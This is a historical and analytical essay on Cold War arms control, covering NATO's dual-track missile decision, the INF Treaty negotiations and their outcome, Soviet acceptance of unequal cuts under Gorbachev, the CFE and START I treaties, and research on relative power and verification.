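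The Pershing II missile alarmed Soviet leaders. American engineers had extended its range from about 800 kilometres to 1,800, enough to reach the western edge of Moscow from West Germany. Soviet officials insisted that it could fly 2,400 kilometres and strike within five to eight minutes of launch, while NATO's experts put the flight time at 15 to 20 minutes. According to Gassert and colleagues, West German diplomats realised in 1983 that both sides had a point, because the Warsaw Pact needed about ten minutes to confirm a launch and its leaders would have had only the last few minutes to react.

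NATO added a second missile to the Pershing II mainly for political reasons. West Germany refused to be the only host, and a Pershing II based further west would have reached less Soviet territory. The Americans therefore adapted the Tomahawk, a naval cruise missile, so that it could be launched from a ground vehicle. It was slower than the Pershing II but very accurate, with a longer range. West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands were to host the cruise missiles.

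The ministers described the deployment as "the foundation for the pursuit of serious negotiations". They wanted equal ceilings and equal rights for the two superpowers, and said they would review how many missiles NATO needed in light of any results from the talks. Unlike Acheson's policy, the dual-track decision settled in advance how much strength was enough, because it fixed the number of missiles, the date of their arrival and the main terms NATO would accept.

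NATO was weaker than the Soviet Union in land-based missiles of this range. It would not accept a limit on its own missiles that left the Soviet Union ahead, much as the parity thesis predicts of a weaker side.

### The zero option and the walk in the woods

Moscow at first refused to talk unless NATO revoked its decision, but it dropped this condition in July 1980. Formal negotiations opened in Geneva on 30 November 1981. The chief American negotiator was Paul Nitze, who had led the drafting of NSC-68.

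Twelve days earlier President Ronald Reagan had announced the zero option, under which the United States would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s. Some of Reagan's advisers did not expect Moscow to agree. According to *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter of the Nitze biography, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told the National Security Council in October that the Soviets would "certainly reject" it, and that the Americans would look like the "White Hats" either way. NSC-68 had recommended such offers as a way to win public support. Reagan himself seems to have been sincere. He wrote in his diary in January 1982 that even one nuclear missile in Europe was too many, and Gassert and colleagues describe a growing view among historians that he consistently wanted to abolish nuclear weapons.

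The terms looked absurd to Moscow, because it would have had to destroy hundreds of existing missiles in return for a promise not to deploy new ones. The Foreign Service Journal (2012) compares the proposal to trading "a bucket of ashes for a bucket of diamonds". The Soviet counter-proposal was just as one-sided. Each side would cut its medium-range missiles and aircraft in Europe to 600 by 1985 and 300 by 1990. British and French weapons would count toward the Western total, leaving no room for new American missiles. Soviet negotiators defended the proposal with their old principle of "equality and equal security".

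In July 1982 Nitze tried to break the deadlock. On a walk in the woods outside Geneva, he showed his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, papers outlining a deal he had not cleared with Washington. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe. Each American launcher held four cruise missiles and each SS-20 carried three warheads, so the United States would have 300 warheads there and the Soviet Union 225. In return, the Americans would give up the Pershing II. The Soviet Union could also keep 90 SS-20s in Asia.

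Washington and Moscow both rejected the formula. A National Security Council official complained that Nitze had "strayed way off the reservation", and the Pentagon objected to giving up American ballistic missiles while the Soviet Union kept its own. Bohlen and colleagues consider Moscow's lack of support the more important reason for the formula's failure. Soviet leaders apparently still hoped that West European protests would stop the deployment without their giving up SS-20s in exchange.

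When the United States rejected Nitze's formula in 1982, nobody in Washington had good reason to expect a Soviet leader who would give up every SS-20. The refusal looks shrewd in hindsight because the formula would have left the Soviet Union with 165 of them, while the 1987 treaty eliminated them all.

Both governments moved a little in 1983. In March Reagan offered an interim agreement that would allow each side the same number of warheads, above zero, and by the autumn the United States was proposing 420 each worldwide. The Soviet Union offered to remove 572 warheads if NATO deployed nothing. On 13 November Kvitsinsky told Nitze that Moscow would accept such a deal if Washington proposed it. Four days later, according to Time's *A Soviet Walkout*, Soviet ambassadors told allied governments that Nitze had proposed it himself. The West German parliament was about to vote on the missiles,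 and the story might have confused its debate. An American paper from earlier that year, the Reagan Library's *Soviet Public Diplomacy on INF* (1983), had concluded that Moscow wanted to stop the deployment altogether, not just reduce or delay it.

### How the allies held together

Moscow's bet on Western disunity was reasonable. The host governments faced elections before the missiles were due, and large peace movements opposed the deployment. In June 1982, about half a million people rallied in New York for a freeze on nuclear weapons. The KGB tried to infiltrate the West European movements, but they were homegrown and arose from a widespread fear of nuclear war.

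West Germany mattered most, because it was to receive all the Pershing IIs. Schmidt, who had done more than anyone to bring about the dual-track decision, came under heavy pressure from his own Social Democratic Party and lost office in 1982. His successor, the Christian Democrat Helmut Kohl, won an election in early 1983 on a promise to carry out the decision. Kohl had unexpected help from France's Socialist president, François Mitterrand, who told the West German parliament that January that he supported the deployment, although France would host none of the missiles. In return, Mitterrand expected Kohl to keep French nuclear weapons out of the Geneva talks.

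The West German parliament approved deployment of the Pershing IIs on 22 November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks the next day. Cruise missiles had already arrived in Britain without provoking a walkout. The Soviet Union had also kept building missiles, going from 140 SS-20s at the time of NATO's dual-track decision to 360 when its delegation left.

Not all the allies kept to the plan. By November 1987 the United States had deployed 309 of the 464 cruise missiles that NATO had approved for Europe. Richter's figures put 20 of the 309 in Belgium and none in the Netherlands.

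Bohlen and colleagues, some of whom worked on the negotiations, believe that constant consultation and the attempt to reach an agreement sustained the host governments. NATO had set up a special committee in 1979 to follow the talks, through which the allies helped shape American proposals. The interim offer of March 1983 came after such consultations. By then, Reagan's advisers also feared that the zero option was becoming hard to defend in public. William Casey, the CIA director, had warned him in November 1982 that Moscow would soon make an attractive offer and blame American inflexibility when the talks failed.

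Former negotiators might be expected to think that negotiating mattered, but Margaret Thatcher's government, which had little enthusiasm for the talks, seems to have reached a similar conclusion. British officials wanted the new missiles for their own sake. For them, arms control was "the price, not the prize", in a phrase of the historian Oliver Barton that Gassert and colleagues quote. They probably went along with the talks because they believed they could not get the missiles otherwise.

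West Germany probably needed the offer to negotiate in order to deploy the missiles, since Schmidt had struggled to keep his party's support even with it. Nobody can be sure, because no host government tried to deploy without an offer. The talks of 1981 to 1983 achieved nothing, and the Foreign Service Journal calls them "ritualized time-fillers". Kohl also won his election by promising to deploy. Yet even fruitless talks could help a government defend the missiles in parliament, because it could point to two years of effort and a Soviet Union that was still adding SS-20s.

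Western governments avoided a conference on Germany in 1952, partly to protect rearmament, but in 1979 they made talks part of their plan to deploy missiles. The deployment deadline made this less risky, because Moscow could not delay the missiles simply by prolonging the talks.

### From the walkout to Reykjavik

The two governments held no INF talks in 1984. Nitze and Reagan agreed that a new American offer would reward the Soviet Union for leaving the talks. American missiles kept arriving in Europe, the protests lost momentum, and by the end of the year Moscow was quietly signalling that it wanted to return.

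In January 1985 Secretary of State George Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed on new three-part negotiations covering intermediate-range missiles, long-range weapons, and defence and space. The Soviet side cared most about defence and space. In March 1983 Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for shooting down ballistic missiles, and Soviet negotiators hoped to restrain it by refusing to settle the other subjects separately. The talks opened in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader.

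Over the next two and a half years Gorbachev gave up one Soviet demand after another, for reasons historians still dispute. He stopped asking for compensation for British and French weapons, a step that Bohlen and colleagues date to October 1985 and Gassert and colleagues to 1986. Soviet officials then suggested that each superpower might keep 100 warheads in Europe if the American ones were all on cruise missiles.

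Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986. They agreed to remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe and to keep 100 warheads each, the Soviet ones in Asia and the American ones in the United States. Gorbachev also accepted on-site inspection in principle. But he had tied these terms to limits on SDI, which Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

On 28 February 1987, the Soviet Union announced that it would sign a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Americans presented a draft within a week. In April, Gorbachev proposed to eliminate missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres as well. The only remaining issue was the 100 warheads that the Soviet Union would have kept in Asia. These worried Japan, which would have stayed within their range, and Western Europe, because the Soviet army could have moved the mobile missiles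 back west in a crisis. Gorbachev gave them up in July.

### Allies who could not refuse their own offer

By 1987 several of the leaders who had fought for the American missiles did not want them removed. Thatcher and Kohl thought that the Soviet Union would keep its advantage in conventional forces, and that Western Europe would again depend on American weapons an ocean away. Schmidt had voiced much the same fear ten years earlier. The British foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, told his West German counterpart in February 1987 that he had reservations about the zero option, but that NATO could not reject it while the dual-track decision stood.

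West Germany's air force also operated 72 older Pershing IA missiles, for which the United States held the nuclear warheads, and Moscow wanted these included in the treaty. In June Kohl told parliament that they had never been part of the negotiations. On 26 August he announced that West Germany would dismantle them if the superpowers carried out their treaty. Gassert argues in *West German Politics, the INF Treaty, and the Popular Dynamics of Peace* that Kohl gave way less to foreign pressure than to voters and the liberal party in his coalition. Kohl also wanted the East German leader, Erich Honecker, to make a planned visit to Bonn that September, which a quarrel over the missiles would have put at risk.

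The peace movement had failed to stop the deployment, but Gassert thinks it helped turn West German opinion toward disarmament. An offer that had helped governments defend the missiles in 1983 now obliged them to accept the missiles' removal. Acheson had warned that Moscow would answer offers made for effect with more demands, but in 1987 Moscow accepted this one.

### What each side destroyed

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. Its ban on ground-launched missiles also covered their launchers, and the two countries had three years to destroy both. The table uses the totals that Gassert and colleagues report for May 1991.

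| Range | Soviet missiles destroyed | American missiles destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 5,500 km | 889 (654 SS-20, 149 SS-4, 6 SS-5, 80 cruise missiles) | 677 (234 Pershing II, 443 cruise missiles) |
| 500 to 1,000 km | 957 (718 SS-12, 239 SS-23) | 169 (Pershing IA) |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and the gap in warheads was wider. With three warheads for each SS-20 and one for every other missile, the Soviet missiles could have carried about 3,150 warheads and the American missiles 846.

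The two sides were closer in deployed missiles than in total missiles. In November 1987 the Soviet Union had 470 intermediate-range missiles deployed and the United States had 429, according to data the two governments exchanged. Much of the Soviet excess in the total consisted of missiles in storage and shorter-range types, of which the United States had none deployed. Supporters of negotiation from strength can argue that NATO's deployment secured the unequal cuts. Supporters of the parity thesis can answer that the two sides signed only after NATO had nearly closed the gap in deployed missiles, though the Soviet Union was still well ahead in warheads because each SS-20 carried three.

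The INF Treaty covered only about 3 to 4 per cent of the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals. It did not limit missiles on ships, submarines or aircraft, and it let each country remove the nuclear warheads before destroying the missiles. By 1990 the United States was preparing to reuse the Pershing II warhead in a new bomb.

Inspection was the greater break with the past. Soviet governments had resisted on-site foreign inspection since the Baruch Plan. Now they handed over lists of missiles and sites, and let Americans check the lists and watch Soviet crews crush, burn or blow up the missiles. For 13 years each country could also make short-notice inspections, up to 20 a year at first and 10 a year by the end. A team had to give only 16 hours' notice and could wait until it had landed to name the site. The host country then had nine hours to take the team there. Inspectors also continuously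 monitored the gates of former missile factories. The five NATO countries that hosted American missiles, along with East Germany and Czechoslovakia, agreed to admit inspectors too, so Soviet officers could visit American bases in Western Europe.

### Why the treaty ended

The INF Treaty had no expiry date and lasted 31 years. It bound only the United States and the Soviet Union, and later the Soviet successor states, while China, Pakistan, Iran and others kept building missiles with the ranges it banned. In 2005 Russia's defence minister complained about this to his American counterpart. Two years later he said Russia wanted such missiles in its south and east, according to Eric Edelman's brief for CSBA. Russia and the United States invited other countries to join the ban, but none did.

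Edelman believes that Russia decided around 2008 to develop missiles that violated the INF Treaty. The United States accused Russia of a violation in 2014 and later identified the weapon as the 9M729 cruise missile. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of violating the treaty too. After more than five years of argument, the Trump administration withdrew on 2 August 2019. It objected to keeping a treaty that only one side obeyed, and it saw a use for conventional missiles in the ranges the treaty banned. American officials were also concerned about China's growing missile force.

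Acheson had said that an agreement lasts only as long as the situation it records. In 1987 that situation was a contest in Europe between two alliances, and the INF Treaty settled it well. But the treaty did not cover a third country's missiles, which by 2019 mattered to both parties.

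## Why Soviet leaders accepted unequal cuts, 1985 to 1991

Under the INF Treaty the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Over the next four years it also accepted the larger cuts in tanks and heavy long-range missiles. Running for re-election in 1992, President George H. W. Bush credited American strength: "We said 'peace through strength,' and it worked." Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* sets this claim against the recollections of Mikhail Gorbachev, his aide Anatoly Chernyaev and the former ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin, who all denied that American military power had intimidated them. Bush had reason to claim credit, and the former Soviet leaders had reason to deny that anyone had forced their hand, so what Soviet leaders told one another at the time is better evidence than either account.

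### Pressure from the West

The narrow version of Bush's claim concerns the missiles in Europe. *The Dual Track Decision and the INF Treaty*, a US Army thesis by Sherrett, argues that NATO's deployment eventually let the United States negotiate from a position of strength. The broader version credits a plan that Reagan's admirers see in two secret directives from 1982 and early 1983, according to *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018) by the historian Melvyn Leffler. The directives called for building strength, pushing back Soviet expansion and encouraging change inside the Soviet empire.

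Soviet records show that the Pershing II frightened Moscow. While preparing for a summit, Gorbachev called it "a gun pressed to our temple", as Savranskaya and Blanton report in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*. His military supporters backed the INF Treaty because it removed the American missiles that could reach Soviet targets fastest. Without the Pershing II deployment, Gorbachev would have had much less to gain by giving up the SS-20s.

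The deployment explains the timing less well, because Moscow's first response was to walk out of the talks. Dobrynin wrote in his memoirs that Reagan's belligerence had "backfired" because Soviet leaders prepared for a long confrontation. Defenders of the strength account can answer that pressure takes time to work and that few American missiles were in place when the Soviet delegation left in 1983, but Moscow did not offer to remove all its SS-20s from Europe until 1986, under a new leader.

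The political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen concluded in a 1991 International Security article, "Did 'Peace through Strength' End the Cold War?", that Western strength could not by itself account for the INF Treaty. Soviet leaders could have responded to the new missiles by deploying more of their own, and he thought Gorbachev's different ideas about security explained why they did not. He also traced the zero option partly to West German Social Democrats and the peace movement, which weakens the case for crediting it to a policy of strength.

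American policy may also have helped after 1985 by reassuring Gorbachev. Leffler argues that Reagan did this through his sincerity, his wish to negotiate and his dislike of nuclear weapons. Many of Reagan's advisers distrusted Gorbachev and disdained the president's hope of abolishing nuclear weapons. If Leffler is right, the same build-up would have achieved less under a president who shared their views.

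### Gorbachev and the "new thinking"

Gorbachev and his advisers called it "new thinking" to hold that no country could make itself safe by threatening others, and that nobody could win a nuclear war. Part of this view came from the Soviet army. Its war plans called for an advance of 150 kilometres a day into Western Europe. Studies by a General Staff institute in 1968 and 1972 found that troops on a nuclear battlefield could not advance even 50 kilometres a day, and that most of them would die of radiation poisoning. Communist doctrine required plans that ended in victory, so the planners kept these findings largely to themselves. The findings meant that the Soviet lead in missiles aimed at Western Europe was less useful than it appeared.

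In January 1986 Gorbachev publicly proposed to abolish all nuclear weapons by the end of the century. In the first stage, the superpowers would halve their strategic forces and remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had supervised the drafting. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, the drafters thought Washington would almost certainly refuse, and that if it accepted, the Soviet army would keep its advantage in conventional weapons. Gorbachev took the plan more seriously. His spokesman Andrei Grachev later wrote that by adopting a plan from the General Staff, Gorbachev trapped his own generals into supporting deep cuts. Some of Reagan's officials had offered the zero option in 1981 expecting Moscow to refuse it, but Reagan, like Gorbachev, was serious about his proposal.

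Gorbachev's demand for limits on SDI, the American missile-defence programme, still blocked an agreement at Reykjavik that October. Over the following months he came to fear SDI less, partly because Soviet physicists such as Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev doubted that it could work. On 25 February 1987 his adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to seek an agreement on the missiles separately from SDI, and the Politburo agreed the next day.

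Yakovlev's memorandum, as summarised in the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), fits poorly with the view that American strength forced Soviet concessions. He wrote mainly about American politics, and his urgency came from Reagan's weakness at home. The right was powerful, the Iran-Contra scandal over secret arms sales had weakened Reagan, and fewer than two years remained to reach any agreement with him. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear tests, and a bold offer would limit the damage to its image in Europe. Yakovlev did not argue that the Pershing II or SDI left Moscow no choice, though he may have left out the missiles because everyone in the Politburo already knew about them.

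Gorbachev then gave more than NATO had asked for. The zero option of 1981 covered the SS-20 and its two predecessors. In April 1987 he told Secretary of State George Shultz that he would also eliminate shorter-range missiles, and he offered stricter inspections than Washington was prepared to accept for its own bases. A government that yields only to pressure has little reason to make such offers. Gorbachev's larger aim was a treaty in 1988, before Reagan left office, that would halve strategic weapons. He admitted to the Politburo in July that the cuts were unequal, but argued that clearing Europe of nuclear weapons justified them.

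Gorbachev made some concessions only under American pressure. The hardest for his generals to accept was including the Oka, a new mobile missile that NATO called the SS-23. The Soviet army had tested it only to 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit of 500. Shultz insisted on including it, and said the United States would otherwise have to deploy similar missiles in Europe. Gorbachev gave way while Akhromeyev was out of the room. The generals' case was weaker than they admitted, because a document written that October for a Soviet committee on arms policy put the missile's real range at up to 600 kilometres.

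The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime". Then, in late May, a West German amateur pilot flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed near Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov with the more loyal Dmitry Yazov. Ideas influenced Soviet policy because Gorbachev, their leading supporter, could choose his own ministers and keep generals out of meetings. In 1983, the Soviet Union did not have a leader with both those ideas and that power.

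### Scientists and peace movements

Some of the new thinking came from abroad. In *Unarmed forces*, Evangelista (1999) used Russian archives and interviews to trace the influence of networks such as Pugwash, which brought together scientists from both blocs, and International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. Gorbachev said that the new thinking had "absorbed the conclusions and demands" of scientists, physicians and antiwar groups (quoted by History News Network). But he also had reason to flatter these groups, since he wanted Western public opinion on his side.

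Scientists' access to Gorbachev is easier to show than their influence on any particular decision. Early in 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, told an international forum in Moscow that progress on arms control should not wait for a deal on SDI. One American author credits this speech with breaking the deadlock. Savranskaya and Blanton disagree, because Gorbachev's internal papers point to other people, above all Yakovlev.

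These contacts also went back to the 1950s, so they cannot explain why Soviet policy changed in 1987. They gave Gorbachev arguments that his predecessors could have heard and did not act on. The mass protests do not explain the timing either. In the early 1980s they gave Moscow a reason to hold out, but by 1987 they had the opposite effect. Yakovlev and the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, feared losing the trust of West Europeans and wanted a concession that would win it back.

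### An economy that could not keep up

Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, argue that most accounts of Gorbachev's "new thinking" underrate the economic trouble that made it attractive. Soviet growth had been slowing since 1960 and fell sharply from the mid-1970s. In the decade before Gorbachev took office, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one. Britain had rethought its whole foreign policy before the First World War after its growth trailed Germany's by slightly less than that. The armed forces took 15 to 20 per cent of Soviet output, at least four times the American share, and subsidies to Eastern Europe were growing.

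The technology gap worried Soviet officers most. In 1987 Soviet factories made 51,000 personal computers and American ones nearly 8.7 million. Western companies were also sharing research and spreading production across many countries, especially in electronics and aerospace, while the Soviet Union had to develop almost everything within its own bloc. In the 1950s it had caught up in missiles and hydrogen bombs by concentrating resources on them, but its economy was growing fast then.

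Brooks and Wohlforth test their account on officials who disliked Gorbachev's new thinking. If those ideas had created the impression of crisis, these officials should not have shared it. Yazov, who joined the attempted coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, later said that the Soviet Union "simply lacked the power" to oppose all the NATO countries. Akhromeyev, who killed himself when the coup failed, had written that the economic means for military confrontation were exhausted. Self-serving memoirs by conservatives who blamed Gorbachev for the Soviet collapse would more likely have claimed that the country could have carried on. A diplomat's notes also record Igor Belousov, head of the Soviet commission on military industry, telling a meeting that the country needed a strategic arms treaty "like we need bread and water" and could accept a two-to-one disadvantage.

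The economic figures below come from Brooks and Wohlforth.

| Year | Soviet growth (%) | Budget deficit (% of GDP) | Main Soviet step on arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 4.1 | 2.4 | Offers to remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe, as part of a package |
| 1987 | 1.3 | 6.2 | Signs the INF Treaty |
| 1988 | 2.1 | 8.8 | Announces a unilateral cut of 500,000 troops |
| 1990 | −12 | 14 | Signs the treaty on conventional forces |
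| 1991 | −13 | 20 | Signs START I |

As the table shows, Gorbachev made his main concessions on missiles before the worst of the economic crisis, which is a difficulty for the economic account of the INF Treaty. His first five-year plan raised military spending, and by Brooks and Wohlforth's own account his foreign policy became truly radical only in 1988, after his attempt to speed up the economy had failed. But he was already worried about the future. A week before Reykjavik he told the Politburo that if they could not prevent another round of the arms race, "we will lose it, because we are already at the limit of our capabilities".

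Decline does not explain 1983 well either. Politburo members had been discussing the country's decline since about 1980, and it had already made them reluctant to send troops into Poland. They capped the growth of military spending but otherwise hoped to carry on as before. Wohlforth argues elsewhere that balance-of-power theories predict that a declining Soviet Union would appease the stronger superpower. He grants that other policies were possible, and Soviet leaders did choose a policy other than appeasement for several years.

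Economic decline and Gorbachev's ideas explain the unequal cuts better together than separately. Decline gave any Soviet leader a reason to retreat and left opponents of retreat without a convincing alternative. Even Evangelista, who doubts that the military wanted reform at the start, agrees that the shortage of money weakened resistance to it. Gorbachev decided when to act, which weapons to give up first and how far to trust the West. American arms spending made competition more expensive, but Soviet officials were troubled by how their country compared with the whole economy of the United States and its allies. NSC-68 had predicted that this economic advantage would matter in the long run.

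### The treaty on conventional forces

In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million troops without asking for anything in return. The Politburo discussed whether to publish the true cost of defence at the same time, but Gorbachev refused because the cuts would seem absurdly small to anyone who knew that figure.

He hoped that a less threatening Soviet Union would face a less united West, and he was partly right. According to The New York Review of Books, the speech strengthened West German opposition to new short-range nuclear missiles. Chancellor Helmut Kohl, who had pushed through the Pershing II deployment, now said that a decision on replacing the short-range Lance missile could wait at least two years.

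Negotiations on conventional forces opened in March 1989, after more than 15 years of talks on troop cuts in Central Europe had produced no agreement. By the Warsaw Pact's own published count, its members had about 59,000 tanks in Europe in early 1989 and NATO had about 31,000. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 countries signed in Paris in November 1990, allowed each alliance 20,000. On those figures, the Warsaw Pact had to give up about two-thirds of its tanks and NATO about a third. The treaty also limited each alliance to 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters.

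The Soviet army kept thousands of tanks out of the cuts by moving them east of the Ural Mountains, beyond the area the treaty covered. Still, the Soviet retreat was what Western governments had wanted since 1950, when NSC-68 opposed giving up atomic weapons as long as the Soviet army threatened Western Europe.

The treaty fits Acheson's view that agreements record existing facts. The communist governments of Eastern Europe had fallen in 1989, and Hungary and Czechoslovakia had already arranged for Soviet troops to leave. A united Germany joined NATO in October 1990, on the terms Stalin had been unwilling to accept in 1952. Geiger's *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option* reports that Kohl later called the dual-track decision the most important step toward unification. But Kohl had staked his career on that decision, and the Berlin Wall opened four years after the INF talks resumed, with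 Soviet retreat and revolutions in Eastern Europe in between.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe does not fit well with the claim that parity produces arms control, because the Warsaw Pact had far more tanks than NATO when negotiations began. The equal ceilings were a result of those negotiations. The Soviet Union gave up its lead because it could no longer afford it and expected its position to get worse. *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) presents a simple model in which a stronger side accepts a smaller lead when it cannot afford to keep competing and also either expects international tensions to ease or thinks the existing balance is dangerous. Gorbachev met the first condition and at least one of the other two.

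Nuclear parity may still have helped. Brooks and Wohlforth note that nuclear weapons gave Soviet leaders a margin of safety, which made retreat easier to accept. The Soviet Union did not need 59,000 tanks to survive when it could destroy any attacker with nuclear weapons. Parity in one kind of weapon can therefore make it safer to give up superiority in another.

### START I

Bush and Gorbachev signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty in Moscow on 31 July 1991, less than three weeks before the attempted coup. It limited each country to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers carrying a total of 6,000 warheads. By the treaty's counting rules, the United States had started with about 10,600 warheads and the Soviet Union with about 10,300, so under these rules the two countries agreed to nearly equal cuts.

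Some of the details were less equal. The Soviet Union had to halve its force of 308 heavy missiles, a type the United States did not have. A bomber that carried only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many weapons it held, which favoured the United States because it had more bombers. Soviet conservatives objected to the bomber rules. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the Reagan and Bush administrations spoke of a stable balance while reshaping it in America's favour, much as Maurer argues that Nixon's officials had done in SALT.

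The main limits on strategic arms barely changed as the Soviet economy and alliance fell apart, which suggests that Soviet weakness did not dictate the terms. Negotiators had settled on 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads at Reykjavik in 1986, and by the end of 1987 they had agreed to halve the Soviet force of heavy missiles. Washington's biggest gain from waiting came in 1989, when Moscow stopped making a strategic arms treaty depend on limits to SDI, the US missile defence programme.

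Gorbachev had wanted to sign the treaty in 1988. In October 1987 he pressed Shultz to draft its main provisions in time for the Washington summit, but Shultz would not commit himself. They also disagreed over how long both countries should promise to stay in the ABM Treaty. The National Security Archive blames disputes inside the Reagan administration for such missed chances, though Gorbachev also contributed to the delay by insisting on linking the treaty to missile defence. The delay did the United States little harm in the end, but nobody in Washington could have known in 1987 that the Soviet Union would last long enough to sign.

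Rough parity in strategic weapons had held since the 1970s. During that time the two countries signed SALT II but never ratified it, broke off talks in 1983, and later agreed to the deepest cuts of the Cold War. Parity made the 6,000-warhead ceiling easy to propose and defend, but it cannot explain the timing of the agreement because it had not changed. Western pressure does not explain the timing either, since Moscow responded to it by walking out of talks in 1983 and by making concessions from 1986. Between those years the Soviet leadership's view of the future changed. Gorbachev believed that his country would lose a longer arms race and could safely stop competing.

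## What research says about relative power and arms control

When Gorbachev accepted unequal cuts, his ideas, the Soviet economy and relations with the West were all changing, so this case alone cannot show which change mattered most. Political scientists try to get round this by comparing many agreements or modelling how rivals bargain. Few have tested relative power directly, and their results conflict.

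### When do the weaker and the stronger side sign?

Morriss considered parity the necessary condition for serious Soviet agreements. He divided the years from 1899 to 1987 by ruler, sorted each government's attitude into four grades, from staying away from talks to signing a treaty, and looked for the influence that best matched the changes. He also observed that Soviet interest in an agreement declined in the late 1950s, when the Soviet Union seemed to lead in intercontinental missiles, which extends the parity argument to a side that thinks it is ahead.

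Morriss's broad definition of parity protects the theory from contrary evidence, as the 1963 test ban shows. In his chapter on Khrushchev, he stresses that the Cuban missile crisis had publicly confirmed Soviet inferiority, yet in his conclusion he counts the treaty as one based on "a parity of explosive power". Morriss acknowledges that he has few cases and calls his conclusions suggestive rather than predictive. He also studied only the Soviet Union, so he cannot show when Washington was willing to sign.

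Lippert and Jordan Becker examined 29 European agreements on conventional weapons since 1918 to learn when a stronger state accepted a loss of relative power. They found only seven such cases. Most of the agreements fixed the existing military balance, even if it was unequal, or set up a buffer zone where the armies had stopped.

Unequal rivals have therefore signed many binding limits, which counts against the strong version of the parity thesis and fits Acheson's view that agreements register facts. But some of the 29 agreements ended wars, and a government that signs because it is losing a war has far less choice than the Soviet Union had in the 1950s, when it could refuse American terms and keep building weapons.

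Lippert and Becker made their predictions with the model that fits Gorbachev's tank cuts. In that model, a stronger side gives up some of its lead only if it cannot afford to keep competing. The table compares their predictions with what happened.

| Prediction | Stronger side lost relative power | Stronger side kept its position |
|---|---|---|
| It would lose relative power | 4 | 3 |
| It would keep its position | 3 | 19 |

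Their predictions were right in 23 of the 29 cases, but always predicting that the stronger side would keep its position would have been right in 22. They failed to predict some of the stronger side's losses, including Britain's in the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935. They suggest that the stronger side gave up little in such cases, because the agreement left its other forces alone. They also had to judge from historical accounts how leaders saw their situation, so another researcher might score some cases differently.

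Tobias Risse measured governments' stated support for arms control, whether or not they signed agreements. In *External Threats, Internal Threats, and State Support for Arms Control* (2022), he coded whether each of 1,178 resolutions adopted by the United Nations General Assembly since the Cold War strengthened or weakened arms control, then scored each country's votes. He expected external threats to have no net effect on support, because a country with a dangerous rival has more reason to want weapons but also more to gain from limits on that rival. In *External threats and state support for arms control* (2024), he found no significant effect.

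The result is different when the rival is a major power. Risse's 2025 study found that such a rivalry is associated with lower support for arms control, but only among countries that are not major powers themselves, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control*. He argues that major powers can shape negotiations to escape limits that still apply to their weaker rivals, but that when both rivals are major powers, each can offset the other's influence.

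This supports a modest form of the parity argument, because a much weaker country has good reason to expect bad terms. It does not explain why Moscow refused a freeze in 1964, since the Soviet Union was a major power by any definition. Voting for a resolution also commits a government to much less than limiting its own forces does. Most scholars count only seven major powers since the Cold War, so the finding that rivalry makes no difference among them depends on very few countries.

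### Why research on war answers a different question

There is much more research on whether equal or unequal powers are more likely to fight. In *Peace Endangered* (1976), an attack on détente, the political scientist R. J. Rummel reported that neither parity nor superiority in military capability was associated with peace between pairs of countries. He also analysed thousands of dealings between governments and found that trade, student exchanges and other kinds of cooperation were not associated with less conflict.

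Rummel still wanted the United States to regain its military edge. He thought a country's power depended on its interests and will as well as its weapons. He believed the Soviet Union was more determined to win the Cold War, and that American superiority had made up for this. His statistics did not establish this view. He also wrongly expected the Soviet Union to be able to destroy the American strategic arsenal in a first strike by 1981 at the latest. His analysis did not account for the distance between countries, although neighbours are more likely to fight than countries far apart. Later researchers who did account for distance found that countries with closer economic ties fight less.

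Even a reliable finding about war would not settle the dispute over arms control. Rivals can stay at peace for years without limiting their weapons, as the superpowers did in the 1950s, or sign treaties and later go to war, as the United States and Japan did after the naval agreements of the 1920s and 1930s. Some scholars hold that war becomes more likely as a rising power challenges the leading one. The parity thesis implies that limits on central weapons become easier to agree on at about the same time. Both claims could be true, because a greater danger of war gives rivals a stronger reason to negotiate.

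### Enough openness to catch cheating, but not too much

Other researchers think verification matters more than relative power. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals don't save the money they would spend on an arms race by agreeing in advance to the settlement it would produce. They consider the usual answer, fear of cheating, incomplete because a government can prove its compliance by giving inspectors enough access.

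Inspectors who check for cheating can also learn a country's military weaknesses, which made Soviet leaders wary of them. Coe and Vaynman conclude that a deal needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

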